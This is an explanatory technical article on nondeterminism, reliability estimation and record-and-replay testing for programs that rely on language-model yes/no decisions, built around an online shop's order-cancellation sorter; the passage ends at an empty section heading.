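# Determinism, testing and residual failure rates in software that relies on language-model decisions

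## What a model-based decision is, and how it can fail

A model-based decision is a choice that a computer program makes by calling a large language model (a neural network trained to predict text). The choice is usually between yes and no or among a few labels. Programmers use such calls when the choice depends on what a piece of writing means, which ordinary rules capture badly. Examples include deciding whether a document is relevant to a lawsuit or which department should get a complaint. The rest of the program is conventional code that sends the model some text, reads back a word and acts on it.

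Suppose an online shop receives 20,000 customer messages a day. Its mail sorter is a short program that sends each message to a language model with a fixed instruction, called the prompt: "Does this message ask to cancel the order? Answer with one word, yes or no."

```
answer = ask_model(PROMPT, message)
if answer == "yes":
    cancel(order)
```

Nobody reads the message before the order is cancelled or shipped. A wrong "yes" cancels an order the customer wanted, and a wrong "no" ships one they didn't. A keyword search for "cancel" would be cheaper and would always give the same answer to the same message, but it would miss "I've changed my mind, please send nothing" and wrongly match "whatever you do, don't cancel". The shop pays for a model because a good one usually gets both right. But nobody wrote down the rule the model applies, so nobody can tell from reading the code which messages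 it will get wrong.

### How the one-word answer comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, go through the arithmetic of a single step. From all the text so far (here the prompt and the customer's message) the model computes one number, a score, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

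probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks the next token. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete.

The running example is a customer-support system with four possible next moves on a refund request. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking for clarification 1.0 and denying the request −1.0. At temperature 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Halving the temperature raises the probability of looking up the order to 87%, and doubling it lowers that probability to 45%. Temperature changes how often the system picks lower-ranked moves, but not the ranking itself. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so implementations usually take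 the top-scoring token.

Only two tokens, "yes" and "no", matter for the mail sorter. If "yes" scores 2 points above "no" on some message, the sorter answers "yes" about 88% of the time at temperature 1. In roughly one run in eight it answers "no", and the order stays in place. At temperature zero it should answer "yes" every time.

The shop may not be able to set the temperature to zero, even though that looks like the obvious setting. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for developers says that Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error for any non-default temperature. AWS's technical page *Claude Fable 5* lists 1.0 as the only temperature that model accepts. Fable 5 also generates reasoning before each answer, which can't be switched off, so the final "yes" or "no" depends on every token sampled in that reasoning. Even on the older models that allowed zero, Anthropic says the setting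 "never guaranteed identical outputs". Tiny numerical differences on the provider's servers can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

### Repeatability, stability and correctness

Someone who asks for a "reliable" sorter may mean any of three things. Repeatability, which engineers call determinism, means that the same message always gets the same answer. Stability means that rewording a message without changing its meaning doesn't change the answer. Correctness means that the answer is right.

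Suppose a customer writes, "Please cancel my last email. I do want the order after all." The sorter should answer "no", but suppose it answers "yes" on all of a thousand runs. On this message it is perfectly repeatable and always wrong. It may well be stable too, if it also answers "yes" to the rewording "Scrap what I wrote yesterday about cancelling, keep the order".

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from correctness. They studied agents, programs in which a model takes a series of actions to complete a task. They ran each task five times and computed (2 × success rate − 1)² for each. An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, as does one that fails all five times, while one that succeeds half the time would score 0. All 15 models scored poorly on this measure, even at temperature zero where that setting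 was available. The tasks took many steps, though, and a one-word answer has fewer points at which runs can diverge.

Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions. They give the example of a system that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Models differed a lot in their sensitivity to rewording, and the newest ones generally showed modest improvement. The same models coped well with injected technical faults such as failed tool calls, although that might seem the harder test.

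A model's average accuracy can stay nearly constant when questions are reworded, even if its answers to individual questions change. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, with random sampling switched off, on factual and mathematical questions and paraphrases of them. A model wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks screened out those that changed the meaning. Accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 percentage points, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right largely cancelled out. But on as many as 23% of the questions, the answer to the original wording was graded differently from most of the answers to the rewordings, and up to 47% of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting answers. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that 15–30% of benchmark questions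 drew two or more different answers across paraphrases.

These percentages probably overstate the problem for a mail sorter on a current model. Faghih and colleagues tested models no newer than GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, and an obscure trivia question is harder than most requests to cancel an order. But with any model, answers that flip from right to wrong can cancel out those that flip from wrong to right, so a shop that compares two prompts by accuracy alone could start mishandling a different set of customers and see no change.

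### Random errors and systematic failures

Wrong answers also differ in how often they recur when the program runs again on the same input. A systematic failure recurs nearly every time, while a random error appears in only some runs. The message about cancelling an email produced a systematic failure. The message on which "yes" led by 2 points produces random errors at temperature 1, assuming "yes" is right.

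Researchers distinguish consistent from inconsistent errors in more than one way. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's wrong answer at temperature zero and sampled 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. If all 15 meant the same as the first, they called the error self-consistent; otherwise they called it inconsistent. This test is strict, because an error that recurs in 14 of the 15 answers still counts as inconsistent.

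In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure how consistent a model's errors are without using a cut-off. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question from one fixed model and split the total error into bias, the tendency to settle on a particular wrong answer, and variance, the scatter between runs. Their main measure is the share of error due to variance, which is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if every error is inconsistent. This share doesn't measure how often a model errs. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that when a model's most common answer to a question is correct, the method counts almost all the error on that question as variance, however rare the error is. A sorter that errs in 1 of 30 runs and one that errs in 14 of 30 would therefore both score close to 1.

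Two sorters with identical error rates can therefore behave very differently. Suppose sorter A has a 1-in-1,000 chance of error on every message, while sorter B is always right on 999 messages in 1,000 and always wrong on the remaining one. Each makes about 20 errors a day. If A cancels an order by mistake and an engineer resends the message, A will almost certainly get it right, which is confusing because the fault seems to have vanished. If B makes the same mistake, it will repeat it when the engineer resends the message and whenever a customer complains in the same words. Rabanser and colleagues note that accuracy alone does not distinguish the two.

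Most real components presumably fall between A and B, with each message having its own chance of being sorted wrongly. If the sorter is made to always give its most probable answer, each of those chances becomes either 0% or 100%. A message that was sorted wrongly in 10% of runs would always be sorted correctly, and one that was sorted wrongly in 60% of runs would always be sorted wrongly.

### Putting a number on failure

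The failure probability, p, is the number that matters to the shop. It is the chance that a single decision is wrong when the message is drawn from those the sorter receives in use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes this definition from traditional software engineering, where it depends on two further things.

The error rate, p, depends partly on the operational profile, the mix of inputs that the component receives in real use. It is the sum, over all kinds of message, of each kind's share of the mail times its chance of error. If the sorter errs on 10% of messages that mention two orders and on 0.05% of all others, and 0.5% of the mail mentions two orders, p is almost exactly 1 in 1,000. If a holiday sale raises that share to 5%, p rises to about 5.5 in 1,000, or 110 errors a day, with the same model, prompt and code.

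For the same reason, how often a fault is triggered in use matters more than how many faults there are. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A test suite of the hardest messages an engineer can think of helps find faults, but its failure rate is not p, because customers don't send such messages in the same proportions.

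The second thing is a test oracle, which is the rule, reference label, person or other model used to judge whether an output is right. For the sorter, it might be a clerk who reads the message and records what the customer wanted. Clerks make mistakes, and two of them may disagree about "Is it too late to get out of this?" Those errors carry over into any estimate of p. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) require any reliability claim to include at least a definition of failure, a statement of operating conditions and documented evidence, and average benchmark accuracy does not supply all three.

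Testing can only estimate p, and the usual mathematics assumes that trials are independent, so that once p is known, the result of one test doesn't help predict the next. In a simple case, according to Zhao, this requires each test input to be drawn separately from the operational profile, an unchanged configuration, a reset between tests and an accurate oracle. Three hundred test messages written by rewording thirty originals would not be independent, since a sorter that fails on one version of a message will often fail on the others.

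Test results can be used to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest failure probability still compatible with them at a stated confidence. At 95% confidence, a correct method puts the bound below the true failure probability p in at most one test campaign out of twenty. Under a hypothetical rule given by Zhao, a version of a customer-support model is accepted only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations. The rule uses the bound instead of the average because a small test can show a low failure rate by luck.

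How much luck is involved follows from one formula. If each decision is right with probability 1 − p, then n independent decisions are all right with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000. Over a day's 20,000 messages, the sorter makes 20 errors on average, and a day without any is practically impossible. If the shop tests the same sorter on 300 messages drawn at random from its mail, the chance that it gets all 300 right is 0.999^300, or about 74%. A sorter that makes about 20 errors a day will therefore usually pass the test. A sorter ten times better, with about 2 errors a day, would pass 97% of the time, so a pass does little to distinguish the two.

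Repeating the suite every night helps catch only some errors. Sorter A's errors are random, so ten nights amount to 3,000 trials and a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. With sorter B, the ten nights repeat the same 300 trials, and if B gets none of those messages wrong, the suite will pass every time.

The shop's engineers need to know how to make the sorter return the same answer each time, what they can infer from a passing test suite about failures on messages it did not contain, and how to limit the harm from the wrong decisions that will still get through. Nine cases, most of them from 2025 and 2026, are relevant to these questions.

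## Why a thousand identical requests got eighty different answers

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports that a thousand identical requests at temperature zero got eighty different answers. A model makes no random draw at that temperature, so the answers should have been identical. Horace He, working with the AI company, ran the test on Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, using the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". Each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

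The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". Since no version appeared more than 78 times, the 992 must have diverged again later.

The lab then repeated the test with the same model, prompt and temperature but with rewritten arithmetic routines, and all 1,000 answers matched to the last token. They matched because the new routines always added numbers in the same order.

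### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. If it goes from left to right, 1,230 + 4 makes 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. The same thing happens with each of the other 4s, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 1,230 but the second gives 8, and their sum, 1,238, rounds to 1,240. The exact answer is 1,242. Real hardware works in binary and usually keeps more digits, but the order can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

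The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. Servers collect requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch and process them together, because a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) has many processors that would otherwise sit idle. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a chip that has two processors. When a request is alone on the chip, the processors split its sum, each adding one pair of numbers. When there are four requests, each processor takes whole sums and works through them from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would get 1,240 at a quiet moment and 1,230 at a busy one.

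In a language model, such differences slightly alter the scores of the candidate tokens. The top token usually stays the same, but if the top two are almost level, their order can flip, and every later token then depends on different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 requests one at a time through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and then ran them again on a server handling six new requests a second. Typically, the two answers to a request matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and almost no tokens matched after it. Some answers matched for all 512 tokens.

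The variation usually doesn't come from the order in which a GPU's parallel calculations finish, although many engineers explain it that way. Finishing order can affect the result when several calculations add to the same running total, as they do in some GPU programs. The routines that turn a prompt into scores usually avoid this. Either there are enough separate sums for each processor to have its own, or the routine combines the partial sums in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, which is also a highly parallel calculation, and got exactly the same result each time.

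Changing the batch size did alter the result. The lab multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two answers for that row differed by as much as 1,669, though the example was deliberately extreme, with single products as large as a million. The difference should be the same on every run, so a server that received the same set of requests, grouped in the same way, would give the same answers. But each customer controls only one request in the set. Servers built on other kinds of chip have the same problem.

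### Reusing a stored prompt prefix

Answers can also diverge when nobody else is using the server. Most serving programs save time and money by storing their intermediate results for the beginning of a prompt and reusing them when a later request begins with the same words. The mail sorter is well suited to this because each request begins with the same instruction. But the stored results may come from a calculation of a different size from the one they replace, in which the numbers were added in a different order.

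*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of reuse on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, run on two open-source serving programs, llama.cpp and vLLM. The researchers set the temperature to zero and sent one request at a time to rule out effects from batching. Their main workload was 80 tasks of about ten requests each, in which a model used software tools over several turns. With reuse switched off, a second run reproduced the first in all ten configurations, down to the probability of every token. Switching reuse on changed the course of between 36% and 91% of the tasks.

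Those percentages are high partly because one changed token in any of the ten requests counts as a different course. On single maths questions, with the model at its usual 16-bit precision, reuse changed the text of 3.5% of the answers and never changed whether the answer was right. Operators who run models on their own machines often compress the weights to four bits, which raised the share of affected tasks from 37% to 83% for one 7-billion-parameter model on llama.cpp. Most of the increase came from the cruder arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for compressed weights, since only about a third of tasks diverged when the same weights were run through the 16-bit routines.

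The variation was deterministic. When the researchers restored the stored results to a known state, the server gave the same answers every time with reuse and the same answers every time without it, but the two sets of answers differed. The answer therefore depends on both the request and the results the server has stored, which the customer can't see. An engineer who resends a message the next morning to find out why the sorter cancelled an order may get a different answer.

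An operator can remove much of the variation between repeated runs with little slowdown. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second store of whole conversations. Switching it off cut the number of tasks that changed on repetition from 31 of 80 to 1, and raised the average request time from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds. Switching off all reuse is the only way to remove all the variation without new arithmetic routines, but it raised the average to 0.871 seconds.

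Reuse did not make the models measurably less accurate. With reuse, 13 of 1,300 answers to maths questions changed from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Which yes-or-no decisions can flip

When the answer is a single word, rounding differences have only one chance to change it. If "yes" leads "no" by 5 points, a change in the second decimal place of the scores doesn't affect the answer. The answer can flip only for messages where the two tokens are nearly tied.

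*Same Request, Different Answer* also reports how close the top two scores have to be for prefix reuse to change a token. For the four-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers compared the gap between those scores at each position with whether the token there changed. If only two tokens are possible, a gap of g gives the leading one a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), shown in the second column.

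| Gap between the top two scores | Probability of the leading token, if only two are possible | Positions | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 50–52.5% | 42 | 19 (45%) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 52.5–57% | 90 | 22 (24%) |
| 0.3 to 1 | 57–73% | 246 | 20 (8%) |
| 1 to 3 | 73–95% | 629 | 4 (0.6%) |
| Over 3 | Over 95% | 8,038 | 0 |

At 16-bit precision, the gap had to be smaller for a flip to happen. Reuse typically moved the gap by 0.028 points instead of 0.16, and half the flips happened where the gap was below 0.037. The shift may be a different size again on a commercial provider's servers.

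If the provider returns token probabilities, the shop can use them to find the decisions that rounding could change. Rounding could flip a message that gets "yes" at 51%, where the gap is 0.04, but not one that gets "yes" at 99%, where the gap is 4.6. About 0.6% of all tokens in the study had a gap below 0.1. If the same share of the shop's messages were that close, which is only a guess, 120 of the 20,000 it receives a day could get either answer.

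A model that gives "yes" a 51% probability is close to guessing, so the shop probably has more reason to worry about whether those 120 decisions are correct than about whether they repeat.

The final probabilities are less informative when the model reasons before it answers. A near-tie anywhere in thousands of tokens of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion, and the final word may have a probability close to 1 in both cases. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, at temperature zero. Changing only the batch size and the number and type of GPUs moved its accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. Their fix, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but does all the arithmetic in 32. Extra precision makes flips rarer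 but, as Zhao and colleagues note, does not eliminate them.

### Keeping the order of addition fixed

Thinking Machines Lab eliminated the flips by rewriting the GPU routines, called kernels, to add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This property is called batch invariance. Most steps in a language model already have it because they treat each number separately. The three exceptions involve long sums.

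Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires adding up the squares of those numbers. A kernel normally gives each token to one processor. When there are fewer tokens than processors, a fast kernel splits each sum among several processors, which changes the order of the additions. The batch-invariant kernel never splits a sum. This leaves some processors idle, but small batches finish quickly anyway.

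In matrix multiplication, every output is a long sum of products. Kernels divide the outputs into tiles and give each tile to one processor. For small batches, they may also split the sums, or switch to hardware instructions that work on smaller tiles and add in a different order. The lab solved this by using one configuration for every batch size, which it said was about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues found a much larger loss on matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, where the lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations a second, against 527 trillion for the standard one.

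Attention, the step in which a model draws on the earlier tokens of a text, was the hardest to fix. It sums over these tokens, and serving programs often process the stored tokens and the new ones separately, which changes how the sums are grouped. If a kernel works in blocks of 32, then 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones need three blocks and two blocks when processed separately, but only four in total when processed together. The lab's version adds the new tokens to the store first and then processes everything as one sequence, so the number of tokens already stored no longer affects the result.

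Attention sums also need splitting while the model is generating text, because each request then adds only one new token at a time and most of the GPU would otherwise be idle. Kernels usually vary the number of pieces with the load, so they might cut a text of 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number the next. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

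### The cost, and two cheaper designs

All this made the first version slow. On one GPU, an 8-billion-parameter model normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. With the batch-invariant kernels it took 55 seconds, or 42 after the lab improved the attention step. The developers of vLLM and SGLang, another open-source serving program, have since added deterministic modes based on the same idea. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's mode reduced output by 24% to 36% on large offline jobs.

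Making one customer's answers repeatable also slows down other customers' requests on the same server. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, SGLang was handling 11 requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. All 11 had to go through the slower kernels, so total output fell from 931 tokens a second to about 415.

LLM-42, Gond and colleagues' system, puts most of the overhead on the requests that need repeatable answers. It relies on flips being rare. The server generates a few dozen tokens with the ordinary fast kernels, then checks them by running the model over them again, always in a group of the same size. The fixed size keeps the order of addition the same, so the check gives the same result whatever else the server is doing. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the check's token at that point, discards the rest and continues. It also replaces the stored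 intermediate results with those from the check, since the old ones could still affect later tokens. Each check yields at least one new token, so generation always advances.

In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, about 2% below normal speed. It was also tested on eight workloads in which every request needed a repeatable answer. The server had to rewrite 11% of the tokens in the worst workload, a set of long scientific papers, and 2.4% or less in the others.

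CoRun, the system that Zhao and colleagues describe, does not use the check. It fills every batch to a fixed size, 256 places in their tests, with dummy entries, so that the ordinary kernels always add in the same order. On three large models, it produced 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. Every answer matched in the repeatability test, but the test was small, with 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. Zhao and colleagues also give a proof that the design works if the hardware, the software and the number of GPUs sharing the model stay the same. However, padding wastes computation on a quiet server. With a single request in progress, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant mode when the batch had more than 64 places.

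The shop's own server would be lightly loaded, since twenty thousand messages a day is about one every four seconds and a small model takes a fraction of a second to give a one-word answer. The first token of an answer comes directly from the pass in which the model reads the prompt, and both LLM-42 and CoRun make that pass repeatable by keeping other customers' prompts out of it. A shop that ran its own model could do the same by processing messages one at a time with prefix reuse off. This arrangement gave exactly repeatable results in all ten configurations of *Same Request, Different Answer*. It would be too slow for a large provider, but for the shop the main drawback would be a queue at busy times. Some answers might still change whenever the shop replaced its GPU or updated its software.

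### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that engineers are wrong to pursue determinism by default. In their view, reducing a model's probability distribution to one answer per prompt hides the model's uncertainty, the other lines of reasoning it might have followed and the harmful answers it gives only occasionally. A safety test that runs each prompt once will usually miss a dangerous answer that appears in one run in a hundred. They accept that determinism is indispensable for debugging and for regression tests, which check that a change to a program hasn't broken something that used to work.

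The experiments support a narrower claim. In one, Joshi and colleagues had 17 models classify sentences from GLUE, a standard language benchmark, and reworded versions of them. A majority vote over ten answers at temperature 0.7 generally held up better under rewording than a single answer at temperature zero. With Claude, for example, the vote kept 85–91% of its original accuracy, while the single answer kept 79–82%. But the experiment varied the number of answers as well as the temperature, and it did not compare batch-invariant kernels with ordinary ones.

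Deterministic servers can sample too. SGLang's deterministic sampler generates its random numbers from a seed, a starting number that comes with the request. Zhao and colleagues also tested CoRun with sampling, at temperature 0.6. The shop could ask for ten answers with ten different seeds, take the majority answer, and get the same ten answers the next day by reusing the seeds.

Variation caused by the server is also a poor measure of how unsure a model is. For rounding to flip the token after "1918, in", Qwen3 must have given the two continuations almost equal probabilities, yet one appeared 124 times as often as the other. The frequencies reflected the mix of batch sizes on the server far more than the model's probabilities. Joshi and colleagues want variation to reflect the model's uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise", and batch-invariant kernels remove only that noise. Their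 criticism does apply to a team that runs each test message once at temperature zero and treats the result as conclusive. The team would learn more from the probabilities of "yes" and "no", or from a handful of samples.

### What users of hosted models control

Most companies will call a commercial provider's model over the internet, where they can't choose the kernels, the batch size or the hardware. Newer models also offer fewer settings than older ones. Claude Sonnet 5 and later Sonnet models don't allow non-default temperatures, and neither do recent Claude Opus models, according to Griptape's *anthropic_utils*, part of a library for building AI applications. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, according to AWS's *Request and Response*, a developer can set temperature or top_p, which restricts the draw to the most probable tokens, but not both.

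GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is stricter still. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it accepts no custom temperature and returns no token probabilities, so the shop can't ask for the most probable answer or see which answers were nearly tied. Developers can't switch off its reasoning either. The older GPT-5.4 supports both the temperature setting and token probabilities, but only with reasoning off.

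A seed never guaranteed identical answers from a hosted model. OpenAI said that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and a "system fingerprint" all matched. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the current combination of weights and infrastructure. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that some variation is not uncommon even then. A seed fixes the random draws but not the rounding, and Hydari and Iqbal conclude that it usually can't remove the variation caused by how a managed service runs the model. OpenAI also seems to be phasing out the seed. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a developer reports that it is deprecated in the older Chat Completions interface and absent from the newer Responses interface.

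Users still have some control over the version of the model. OpenAI lists dated names such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, each of which refers to one fixed version, alongside undated names such as gpt-6-astra. The name chat-latest refers to whatever model ChatGPT is currently using, and OpenAI changed that model on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. A mail sorter that used this name could start treating some messages differently overnight, with no change to the shop's code.

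Even a dated name fixes only the model, not the system that runs it. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster without changing its weights. Such a change can alter the order in which numbers are added, although OpenAI did not say whether any answers changed. In September it fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna process images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also reuses prompt prefixes, and since May 2026 it has kept them for 24 hours by default, except for customers with a zero-data-retention agreement. *Same Request, Different Answer* did not cover hosted services, so its rates may not apply to them.

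In October 2026 OpenAI introduced the Decisions API, a service designed for components like the mail sorter. A program sends it text or images with up to 400 questions, and GPT-6 Luna returns each answer in a set format. OpenAI says the service is ten times faster than the Responses interface, but doesn't promise in its release notes that the same question will always get the same answer. A shop that needs that guarantee from a hosted model has to store the first answer and reuse it.

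## Recording a model's decisions and replaying them in tests

An engineer can get a repeatable answer from any model by saving its first answer and reusing it. In production, the software applies the saved answer to later copies of the same message. In tests, the saved answer replaces the call to the model, so the team can rerun a past failure as often as they like. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a report on a recorder for AI agents, describes calling the model again as "a new experiment, not a reproduction". The failure may not recur, because of rounding on the server or because the provider has since changed the model.

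### Mocks and recorded responses

The simplest stand-in for a model is a mock, a piece of code that returns answers the programmer wrote by hand. In one test of the mail sorter, the mock might return "yes" so the test can check that the program cancels the order. In a second, it might return "no" to check that the order stays. In a third, it might return "Yes." with a capital letter and a full stop. The sorter's code accepts only "yes", so it would leave the order in place, and the test would reveal a bug unrelated to the model's judgement.

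Genkit's *Testing your AI logic*, a testing guide for an open-source AI framework, points out that the logic around a model call is "ordinary code" that programmers can test as such. Genkit's mock can raise an error on a chosen call, so programmers can test what the program does when the provider is overloaded. Pydantic's AI library has a switch that blocks real model requests during tests, in case a programmer forgets to replace one with a mock.

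A test can also mix mocked and real answers. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe a driver-assistance agent built at BMW. In one test, a mock supplies the opening of the conversation, including the vehicle check. The real model takes over when the driver asks for winter tyres, and the test checks whether the agent books the right appointment. They warn that a test in which every component is a mock shows little about how the components work together. Their evidence that the approach helps is qualitative.

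A recording contains what the model actually returned, which may include answers that the author of a mock would not have thought of. VCR.py, a Python library, records web traffic so that tests can replay it. According to VCR.py's *Usage*, the first run of a test saves each request and response in a file called a cassette, and later runs return the saved response without contacting the server. By default, a request that matches nothing in an existing cassette raises an error. Another mode ignores the saved responses and records everything again.

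The default matching rule is risky for model calls. According to VCR.py's *Configuration*, two requests count as identical if they have the same method and web address. Programs usually send every request to a model service to one address and put the prompt in the body, which the rule ignores. An engineer could therefore rewrite the sorter's prompt, run the tests and get the recorded answers to the old prompt. Adding the body to the matching rule fixes this.

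### Chronicle and cut-point replay

An agent may call a model, use a tool and call the model again, and an engineer who has changed only the tool wants to rerun only the tool. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, September 2026) describes a system of the same name that allows this. The programmer marks each model call, tool call or choice of route as a boundary, a point where a second run could go differently. Whenever the agent crosses a boundary, Chronicle removes secrets and then saves the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. It labels the crossings by name and count, so a model called twice gives agent[1] and agent[2].

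In full replay, every boundary returns its saved output, so no model or tool runs and the test exercises only the code between boundaries. In cut-point replay, the engineer chooses some boundary crossings to run live with new code, and the rest return their saved outputs.

In one of Chawla and Koul's examples, a trading agent was asked to sell about $1,000 of stock and sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The fix is a cap in the tool that places orders. The cut-point test replays the first model call from the record, so the tool gets the same arguments as in the incident. It then runs the tool and the final model call live and checks that the cap blocked the sale. The test fails on the old code and passes on the new. Replaying the tool's output as well would have returned the recorded sale whether or not the cap existed.

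The benchmark has six such incidents. The others include the deletion of a production file and a refund whose amount was taken from the order number. Recording added 23 microseconds per crossing, or 0.008% of an assumed 300-millisecond model call. Full replay made no model calls and gave identical results in all 20 repetitions. In all six cases, the cut-point tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the fix. They also passed after 30 harmless rewordings.

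Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, one at a time, such as swapping one comparison for another. The cut-point tests detected 51 of these changes, while tests that replayed every boundary detected none. The cut-point tests detected every change that let the recorded unsafe action through. They missed the other 141, but no test built from these recordings could have detected 110 of those, because each recording contains only one input. For instance, a cap set too high would pass if it still blocked the recorded sale.

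These results show that the mechanism works, but not how useful it would be on a live system. All six agents used fixed code in place of a model, so they would have repeated themselves without Chronicle too. Each incident had three steps and none of the loops and retries that make real agents hard to reproduce. Chawla and Koul also wrote the incidents, fixes and checks together, and they don't claim that the detection rate would hold elsewhere. Running the final model call live cost nothing in the benchmark, but with a commercial model it would cost money and its output might vary.

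Chronicle's safeguard against mismatches between the recording and the new code is also fairly weak. It raises an error if the code crosses a replayed boundary more or fewer times than before, but not if the crossings happen in a different order. A call that the programmer forgot to mark runs live without warning. NovaFabric is stricter and stops the replay with an error at any divergence.

### What a replayed test can't detect

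Suppose the shop wants to avoid repeating its mistake with the message "Please cancel my last email. I do want the order after all." An engineer changes the cancellation step so that it asks the customer to confirm first. A cut-point test takes the model's wrong "yes" from the record, runs the new step on a test copy of the order and checks that the order is not cancelled. This is a good test of the confirmation step, and it passes even though the model would probably still answer "yes".

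If the engineer rewrites the prompt instead, the recording cannot test the change. Chronicle finds saved outputs by name and position, so it would return the old "yes" regardless of the new prompt. Testing the prompt requires a live call, which provides only one sample of the model's answers.

Replay also can't show whether the model would make the same decision today. If the sorter had used the name chat-latest, its replayed tests would have kept passing on 24 November, when OpenAI changed the model behind that name. Someone has to run the test messages through the live model from time to time to find out whether the recordings are still typical of its decisions.

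Repeating a replayed test adds no evidence about the model either. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a system that reruns an agent many times from a chosen step to estimate how much that step contributed to a failure. The system doesn't reuse saved results between repetitions, because the estimates would then agree perfectly and "report false confidence". For the same reason, the shop learns no more about the model from ten nights of replayed tests than from one.

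### Reusing answers after a crash

Recorded decisions are also useful when a program stops halfway. Suppose the sorter gets a "yes", emails the customer to confirm the cancellation and crashes before cancelling the order. If it restarts and asks the model again, it may get a "no" and ship an order that the customer believes is cancelled.

Workflow engines log the result of every completed call so that a program restarted after a crash doesn't repeat a model call and get a different decision. The engine runs the program again from the beginning, but returns the logged result for each call that had already finished. It makes live calls again once the log ends. Temporal (2025), which makes one such engine, gives the example of a travel-booking agent that books flights to Whistler in Canada and crashes before booking a hotel. Without a log, the restarted agent might book flights to Japan. Temporal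 says that OpenAI built its Codex web agent on the engine.

Replay only works if the program makes the same calls in the same order each time. Temporal's *Safely deploying changes to Workflow code* therefore recommends running recorded histories through changed code before releasing it. *AgentRewind* (2026) uses a similar log to restore an agent to a chosen model call, make that call again and run everything after it live.

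Replaying a log can return an outdated result if a call's input has changed since the result was recorded. Jiang, Pan and Wu (2026), in *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows*, point out that the engines Temporal, DBOS and Restate match a call to its logged result by its position in the sequence and don't compare the inputs. In one experiment, a model edited 20 scripts that had stopped partway, changing a brand colour used in a call that had already finished. An engine that only replayed its log would have returned the result for the old colour in all 20. Jiang and colleagues propose a system that stores a fingerprint of each call's input and stops when the new input doesn't match.

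### An exact-key cache in production

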